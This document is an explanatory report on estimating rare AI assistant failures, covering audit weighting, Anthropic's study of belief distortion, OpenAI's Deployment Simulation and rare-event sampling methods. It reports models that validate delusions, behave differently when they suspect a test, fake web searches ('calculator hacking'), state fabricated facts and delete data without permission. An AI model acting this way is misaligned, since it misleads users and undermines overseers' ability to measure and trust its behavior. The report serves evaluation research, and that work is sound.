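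Error rate = Σ (group's share of all answers × error rate found in that group)

People can use a grader's flags to sort answers into groups for checking. In the earlier example, they could check all 1,090 flagged answers and a random 10,000 of the 998,910 that the grader passed. If they make no mistakes, they will find the 90 real errors among the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, so they don't need to know the grader's specificity.

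The uncertainty now comes from the 10 errors that the grader missed. A random sample of 10,000 passed answers would probably include none of them. By the rule of three, the passed answers could then contain up to about 300 errors, so the total lies between 90 and 390, or 0.9 to 3.9 per 10,000 answers. That range is wide, but checking 11,090 answers at random would have found only about one error. Checking 100,000 of the passed answers without finding an error would narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.2 per 10,000.

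Without the weights, dividing 90 errors by the 11,090 answers checked would give a rate of 0.8%, about 80 times too high. The weights also make the estimate sensitive to a single discovery. If people found one error among the 10,000 passed answers, it would represent about 100 errors, and the estimated total would rise from 90 to 190.

Auditors can also group answers by subject, so that medication questions get enough checks for a separate estimate. Huang and colleagues used a similar approach to direct their specialists toward important and risky claims. If a grader's verdicts still need correcting, auditors should measure its reliability in each group, because false alarms are often more common on hard cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, allows for reviewers' false-positive rates of 5% to 10% on clear cases and 15% to 30% in a group with many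 hard ones.

For more common errors, a random human audit can correct the grader directly. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the error rate that people find in a random subsample and adjusts it with the grader's results:

Estimate = human rate in subsample + λ × (grader's rate in all answers − grader's rate in subsample)

Suppose people find errors in 5% of the subsample, while the grader flags 6.5% of the subsample and 6% of all answers. The subsample apparently contained slightly more errors than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 4.5%. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and when λ is near zero, a poor grader has little effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when graders were weak. But it can't make up for an audit that is too small. At an error rate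 of 1 in 10,000, a random subsample of 20,000 answers would contain about two errors.

### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

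Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one prevents fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairing a program or retraining an assistant can also introduce new faults, so earlier tests don't fully apply to the new version.

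Developers can test AI assistants much faster than aircraft. ChatGPT's users send three billion messages in about 17 hours, and computers could generate that many test answers. The obstacle is judging whether the answers are correct. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that as cheap computing made very long tests feasible, doubts about whether the system that marks the results can be trusted became more important.

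Both 1993 papers examine whether other evidence could make up for the shortfall in testing. One option is to run several independently written programs and take the majority answer. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, which may also be why AI models share so many errors. Butler and Finelli point out that showing the programs are independent enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

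A developer's past successes are only modest evidence that its next project will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, someone with no other information should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. If the target is an extremely low error rate, the developer would also have to show that the first ten projects had met it.

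Mathematical proof can provide much stronger assurance, but only about properties that someone can define formally. A proof could show that a program never displays a dose unless two of its components agree, but not that the dose is right for the patient. A simple design or a small change to a trusted product also justifies more confidence, but this reasoning is hard to apply to a large language model, because the model is complex and retraining can change its behavior in many ways.

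Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining these kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not strong enough to meet the most extreme targets. In 2011 they called the idea that one limit applies to every system absurd. What can be shown depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

They also suggest designing the wider system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safeguards. A pharmacy could similarly run a separate check on every dose an assistant suggests. If the assistant suggests a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 answers and the check misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those, a dangerous dose gets through less than once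 in a million answers. By the rule of three, supporting the two claims separately would take about 30,000 answers with no dangerous dose and 300 dangerous doses that the check caught, compared with three million answers for the combined system. The 300 doses would have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, since a check that catches only obvious overdoses could pass the test and still miss subtler errors.

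## Measuring failures in real and replayed conversations

Checking even a million answers gives an error rate only for the kinds of questions in the sample. To find out how often failures reach users, a developer needs questions in the proportions people ask them, and its own conversation logs are the fullest record of those. Anthropic has used its logs to count harmful patterns in past conversations, and OpenAI has used its logs to forecast how an unreleased model will behave, by having the model continue old conversations.

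### Labeling conversations without reading them

Conversation logs contain medical histories and family quarrels, so researchers can't simply pass them to human annotators. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models read 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that gives researchers totals and summaries rather than individual transcripts.

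A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would form distorted beliefs, hand moral judgments over to the AI, or hand over personal decisions and actions. When it rated a risk moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Finally, it described the behavior in each conversation, and the software grouped similar descriptions and summarized them without quoting anyone.

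On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also meet it. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the published rates probably miss some cases.

### Potential and actual distortion

Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. They rated the potential as severe when Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, whether or not this misled the user. In one recurring pattern, a user suspected surveillance, and over 30 to 50 exchanges Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of it.

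The researchers called the distortion "actualized" when the transcript contained signs that the user had adopted the belief. Some users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Such signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720. The interval covers only chance variation in the sample, not classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, about a fifth of the 720 would be false alarms.

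Sharma and colleagues consider a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found for Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have a severe potential for distorted beliefs, and 48,000 would contain signs of actual distortion. The rates are per conversation, so multiplying them by a count of messages would greatly inflate the total. They also come from one company's models and users in a single week.

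Dividing 0.048 by 0.076, which gives 63%, is not a valid way to estimate the share of people at risk who were misled, because the researchers looked for signs of actual distortion after moderate ratings as well as severe ones. Their closer analysis covered 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe ratings, and that total suggests that visible signs appeared in no more than about a tenth of such cases.

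The 0.076% is not an estimate of the error rate p either. In the cases it counts, Claude mostly validated what users already believed or gave unjustifiably precise answers about things nobody could know, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. An honest mistake about a tax deadline is a different kind of failure and, judging by the factual error rates OpenAI has published, a much more common one.

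### Risky topics and vulnerable users

The risk differed greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. The share was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. The average rate would fall if more programmers signed up, even if Claude became no safer for anyone else.

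In about one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. Both the potential for harm and signs of actual harm were more common among more vulnerable users. If this pattern is real, error rate, uptake and severity probably all rise together for these people, and multiplying the three averages would understate the harm. But the same model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, which may partly explain the pattern, since an alarming conversation could score high on both scales.

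### High ratings for misleading conversations

User feedback may not reliably identify these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and in those where the user seemed to have adopted such a belief. It was below average where users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways they often regretted.

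People evidently penalize harm they notice, but their ratings miss the falsehoods they believe. The user-flagged conversations in OpenAI's factual tests miss these too. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative answer to the same message, so the ratings don't prove that people like being misled. They are still a good reason not to train a model on thumbs-up ratings alone.

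Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite the three harms. This barely changed the share of harmful answers, so the preference model neither strongly favored them nor reliably filtered them out.

### What transcripts leave out

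Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound, because people can act on a false belief without telling the assistant. They are right that the figures miss such cases, but the figures could also be too high as a measure of false beliefs that Claude caused. Many users already held the belief before the conversation, and a transcript can't show what they would have believed without Claude.

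The model that labels a conversation cannot always determine whether a belief is false. The most common subject of potential distortion was what another person thought or felt, and Claude's guess about someone's partner may sometimes have been right.

The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief across conversations or find out how long it lasted. They recommend user interviews and randomized trials, which could help measure uptake and severity.

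### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Labeling real conversations detects failures only after people have received them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tries to forecast failures before a model's release. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
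2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next answer in conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. **Search.** An automated audit looks through the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has described before.
4. **Grade and forecast.** An AI grader checks each answer for every known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

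For GPT-5.4, for example, the simulation forecast 25 hateful answers per 100,000, and the rate after release was 39.

A random sample of real conversations is representative and harder for a model to recognize as a test. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests.

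This advantage may be smaller for newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays. Such signs appeared in 0.76% of the original tasks, which several models had carried out.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore don't cover conversations in which someone uploads a lab result and asks what it means.

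### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. For nine of them, it could compare the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Tracking those nine kinds across three model releases gave 27 changes to predict.

| Changes in the real rate | Simulation predicted the right direction | Challenging prompts did |
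|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation was clearly better than the challenging prompts on large changes, which matter most in deciding whether to release a model. On smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts were right in 9.

The forecasts of exact rates also look accurate at first. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across all 20 categories and the same three releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

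But a high correlation is easy to get, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, and this mostly stays true from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast of no change, but its average score was no better. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories: 8 of the 11 where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

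The 8 out of 11 figure is less useful than it sounds, because before release a developer can see which forecasts differ from the current rates but not which rates will change. In five categories, the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least a factor of two. The real rate then moved in the forecast direction in three of those categories and rose in the other two, where the simulation had forecast a fall.

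One of those two was the largest miss, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. But their audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. A simulation can therefore reveal a problem even if it can't reliably predict how common the problem will be.

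The team finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but after the model's release and after improving the simulation. It made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. After seeing the results, it found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was, and it published the corrected figures.

### Changes in usage and other sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any large gap between the failure rate in that replay and the real rate must come from the simulation, since the model and the kinds of conversation are the same. A gap between GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2's conversations and of its own must come from the change in conversations.

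The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real product, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Web search and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results change over time.

As simulations improve, changes in what people ask could become the larger source of forecasting error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model errs on 5% of questions about legal documents and 0.5% of all others. If legal questions rise from 10% to 20% of all questions, the overall error rate rises from 0.95% to 1.4%, although the model hasn't changed. A forecast based on the old conversations would be about a third too low.

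New tools, news events and the school year can all shift usage in this way. Rates of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than they did between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been a better guide. A developer could also forecast an error rate for each topic and recalculate the total as the mix of topics changes. Neither method would account for uses that begin only because the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

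The method also replays only one answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But in most of the clusters of belief-distorting conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The method could therefore underestimate the harm from a new model that encouraged such conversations.

### Forecasting ordinary factual errors

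Nobody has yet shown that Deployment Simulation can forecast ordinary factual errors. The paper's appendix lists all 20 categories, which range from harassment to false claims of working in the background, and none covers honest mistakes. The closest, "fabricated facts", counts answers that present something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated it was false.

Even there, the simulation's forecast was poor. It predicted 127 such answers per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 322. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been more accurate. Without this one miss, the simulation would have had a better average score than the no-change forecast.

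If 5% of answers contained a major false claim, 2,000 replays would include about 100 such answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Reproducing web search would be a bigger obstacle to forecasting factual errors than running enough replays, and search roughly halved GPT-5.2's error rate in OpenAI's tests. The grader would also have to look facts up, whereas most of the 20 categories can be judged from the conversation and the model's reasoning.

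OpenAI has since used the method mainly to study other risks. In the 54,218 coding tasks, it found serious misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It tested Astra's factual accuracy only on the user-flagged conversations described earlier.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.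 The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some individual errors were much larger than these averages. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study by two members of the same team, reports that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the estimate is one case in 1,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 11,000.

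The forecasts were worst for behavior related to tools and long tasks, a group in which Sheahan and Carroll include fabricated facts. WildChat has little material of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made the estimates only slightly worse on average but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which matters a great deal for false beliefs.

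WildChat is more promising for comparing companies, since anyone can send the same messages to every model. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 messages and 15 models from four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favored OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model, so its agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

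An independent group could use the same approach to compare factual errors, by putting WildChat's questions to several assistants and checking the answers. The ranking of the assistants would be more trustworthy than their measured error rates. The questions are more than two years old, so they include nothing about recent events. Models accessed through a developer's programming interface may also lack the consumer product's web search and instructions.

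### A failure once in ten million conversations

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of replays. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day, but a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including it once. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer would also need a grader that recognized the failure.

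In practice, the lowest failure rate an audit can detect is much higher, because one case is too few to measure a rate or recognize a new pattern. In the audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers assumed they would notice a new kind of misbehavior only if the sample contained at least ten cases. To be nearly certain of getting ten, they needed the misbehavior to occur about once in 35,000 conversations, which would produce 20 cases on average.

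OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages for behavior it already knows how to grade. At the earlier estimate of 4.3 billion ChatGPT messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur more than 20,000 times a day.

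## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

A developer can measure common errors by checking a sample of answers, but a sample of practical size will probably contain no errors that occur only once in a million answers. Missing these errors matters only if they are harmful enough to make up for being rare. Suppose an assistant gives a billion answers and makes the errors below. The harm figures are invented. Each is an average over everyone who receives the false answer, so it combines uptake and severity (u × s).

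| | Mild errors | Grave errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Number of errors | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Average harm per error | $0.05 | $10,000 |
| Total harm | $500,000 | $10,000,000 |

Grave errors cause 95% of the harm in this example, but a developer who checked 10,000 answers would find about 100 mild errors and have only a 1% chance of finding a grave one. Because grave errors are 10,000 times rarer, they cause most of the harm only if each is more than 10,000 times as harmful. If each caused $100 of harm, they would account for a sixth of the total, and a developer could reasonably concentrate on the mild ones. Too little is known about severity to say which case is closer to reality, but a fatal dose could easily be more than 10,000 times as harmful as a wrong opening year.

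### Average rates and the chance of at least one failure

Multiplying the average failure rate by the number of answers gives the expected number of failures, not the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − average rate)ⁿ for n answers.

Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

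For belief harm, it is usually best to estimate the average failure rate, because the harm formula adds up the damage from all answers. At 4.3 billion messages a day, even a one-in-a-billion failure has a 99% chance of happening at least once on any given day, so the chance of at least one failure hardly distinguishes a good model from a bad one. That chance is more useful for failures so damaging that a single one would be unacceptable.

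An assistant chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Each question therefore has its own probability of failure, and the overall error rate is the average of these probabilities over the questions people ask. A rate of one in a million could come from a model that gets every question wrong once in a million attempts, or from one that always gets one question in a million wrong and never fails on the rest. Testers would have to look for rare answers in the first case and rare questions in the second.

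### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the failure probability of one question at a time. They alter the model so that it errs more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can calculate both because a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The estimate is:

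Failure probability ≈ (1 ÷ k) × Σ [h(x) × P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

Here k is the number of answers sampled, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the real and altered models. The term h(x) is 1 if the grader marks x as a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a question has one true answer and two false ones, and the testers draw 100 answers from the altered model. The last two columns show what they would get on average.

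| Answer | Real model | Altered model | Weight | Number drawn | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.9% | 60% | Not needed | 60 | 0 |
| False answer A | 0.06% | 30% | 0.002 | 30 | 0.06 |
| False answer B | 0.04% | 10% | 0.004 | 10 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.1, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.001 for the real model's failure probability, with a standard error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 55,000 answers to be as precise, and 100 ordinary answers would have a 90% chance of containing no error.

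To build the altered model, Angell and colleagues record the real model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They subtract the average activations for answers without the failure from the average for answers with it. Adding some of this difference to the model's activations makes the failure more likely, but adding too much produces answers that the real model would hardly ever give, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore tune the strength of the change, and they can also have the altered model write only the opening of each answer and the real model write the rest.

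### Tests on hallucination and sycophancy

On the benchmarks Angell and colleagues used, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. The tests most relevant to false beliefs used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 leading questions for hallucination and 20 for sycophancy. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an imaginary animal. Llama sometimes replied that it could find no information, but at other times it gave the octopus a Latin name and said it lived in the Indo-Pacific.

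A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. The researchers compared both sampling methods with a reference estimate from 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers to each question. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits.

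Angell and colleagues used leading questions because typical questions would produce either failure too rarely for them to check their estimates. The tests therefore show that the method works for failures common enough to count, but developers would need it most for failures too rare to count. The grader also sees only the question and the answer, and its instructions define hallucination as making up facts to appear knowledgeable, so it could easily miss a plausible but wrong tax deadline.

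A 20-fold saving is also not enough for the rarest failures. Measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 20% takes about 100 million ordinary answers, and a twentieth of that is still five million for a single question. But the saving can be larger when failures are rarer. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead of its activations. For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered model.

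Those events were simple and a computer could verify them, but the estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a very small model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as safe as the old one.

### When the altered model makes different mistakes

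Importance sampling gives correct estimates on average, but almost every individual test can understate the risk if the altered model rarely makes some of the real model's mistakes. In the example above, suppose the altered model gave false answer B once in 10,000 answers instead of once in ten. The weight of B would rise from 0.004 to 4. About 99% of 100-answer tests would then miss B and put the failure probability at about 0.06%, which is 40% too low. In the other 1%, a single B would push the estimate to about 4%, roughly 40 times the true value.

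Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and warn that the sampled answers may not reveal it, because the mistakes that would expose it are missing from the sample. It is a particular concern for belief harm because a model altered to hallucinate may produce mostly obvious fabrications, while the real model's most persuasive errors may be small slips in otherwise accurate answers.

The method used by Angell and colleagues also requires starting examples of the failure, which may be hard to find if the failure is rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model toward a condition that makes the failure more likely. For a question about a medicine, for instance, developers could make the model more likely to state ten times the correct dose. But training toward one wrong number could produce too few samples of other dangerous doses.

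Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the real model rather than an altered one. Their method starts many answers and pauses at intervals. At each pause it copies the partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the total probability unchanged. If ten partial answers together represent 1% of the probability and the method turns them into 100 copies, each copy represents 0.01%. Choosing poorly which answers to copy makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

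Because every answer comes from the real model, researchers can reuse the same sample if they redefine failure. This would suit a study of belief harm, which might need separate rates for minor and serious errors.

### Searching for the questions that cause errors

Importance sampling can also search for rare questions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an early version of this problem, in which the input is random text and the model always gives its most likely next word or word fragment. They estimated how often tiny models would produce one particular output, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Importance sampling, which here favored inputs likely to trigger the output, gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the models' internal values was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling.

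Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. A developer could mistake that zero for evidence of safety. Parulekar and Liu sensibly recommend judging these methods by how much harm each kind of mistake does, since an underestimate can hide a real danger while an overestimate mainly wastes auditors' time.

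*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for ordinary wrong answers. The researchers varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Errors were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers used early errors to learn which values caused trouble, tested those values more often, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven testing. Ordinary sampling required up to 156 times as many runs of the model.

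On another problem, two models had estimated error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss. Arithmetic suits this approach because a computer can work out the right answer and list every version of the question, which it can't do for questions about health or law. But if factual errors are also concentrated in certain questions, everyone who asks one of those questions will tend to get the same false answer, which would make users' errors more correlated.

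Kim and colleagues gave every version of a problem equal weight, but people ask some questions far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a failure rate should always refer to particular users, because two people with different questions can face different risks from the same model. Testers can deliberately look for failures and still get the right rate if they weight each case by how often it occurs in use relative to how often it appears in the test. If children's doses make up half of a test but 0.1% of a typical user's questions, each of those cases gets a weight of 0.002. For a pediatric nurse who asks only about children's doses, the weight would be 2.

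Weighting works only if every kind of failure has some chance of entering the test, and the user-flagged conversations in OpenAI's tests don't meet that condition.

### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Extreme-value forecasting can estimate the risk from questions that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from the failure probability of each question in a test. A question that gets a safe answer once may still have a failure probability of 0.1%. The researchers measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases, then extend the trend to a larger number of questions.

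They first convert each question's failure probability, f, into a score:

ψ = −log(−log f)

The logarithms are natural, and a higher score means a higher failure probability. The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one they note S, the share of questions that score at least that high, and fit a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The worst of n questions should have a score that about one question in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

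ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The formula f = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score ψ back into a probability f. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the highest expected score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that describes the maximum of many random values in a wide range of cases.

Suppose a test of 1,000 questions gives the first two rows below, which correspond to a = −7.68 and b = −21.5. The last two rows are forecasts.

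| Number of questions | Highest expected score | Failure probability of the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | −1.3 | 2.5% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of questions whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n questions once. The harm formula uses the average failure rate, which none of these forecasts gives directly but which can be calculated from the last one. For example, if the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 answers is 10%, the average rate is about one in 95,000.

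### How accurate the forecasts are

In tests on AI-written requests for dangerous information, 86% of forecasts made from 900 questions were within a factor of ten of the actual risk at 90,000 questions. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 are both right, the remaining 28% of forecasts missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method is often useful, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will fail.

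In most of these tests, a failure meant that the model produced one specific sentence, because the probability of a given sentence takes little compute to calculate. The probability of a false answer is harder to calculate because a false answer can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled each question 100 to 500 times and checked the answers for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, probably because the failure probabilities were much larger and left less room for error. Importance sampling could reduce the compute this step requires, and Angell and colleagues successfully used their estimates to predict the worst case among questions they had held back.

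The forecasts are less accurate on real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to messages marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection described earlier. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts for the riskiest messages were too low with all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail: that the highest scores continue along a straight line, and that the test includes the kinds of questions that will cause the worst failures. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns a drug interaction that the model usually gets wrong. A test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of including none of these, while 100,000 real questions would include about ten. If the test missed them, the fitted line would describe only the other questions, and the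 forecast would be far too low.

This may explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates. A single AI model wrote all their requests for a given substance from the same instructions, so the test and the larger set contained the same kinds of question, whereas real users are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum also found that training a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. It is unknown whether such training would work for factual errors.

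### Applying the methods to false beliefs

Outsiders can't use Angell and colleagues' method on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because it requires the model's weights, which they don't have. Extreme-value forecasting requires only a failure probability for each question. Outsiders could estimate these probabilities by asking each question many times, but this would be expensive.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method for estimating the rate of rare behaviors using only prompts and responses. The method multiplies the rates at which responses pass increasingly severe thresholds. If 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 words, 10% of those produce more than 2,000, and 10% of those produce more than 4,000, then one prompt in 1,000 produces more than 4,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models,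 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long responses.

The prompts in that study were artificial strings of text, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their results do not show how common the behavior is in real use. The method also works only for failures that vary in degree, such as a wrong dose, which can be two or ten times too high. Many false statements have no such scale.

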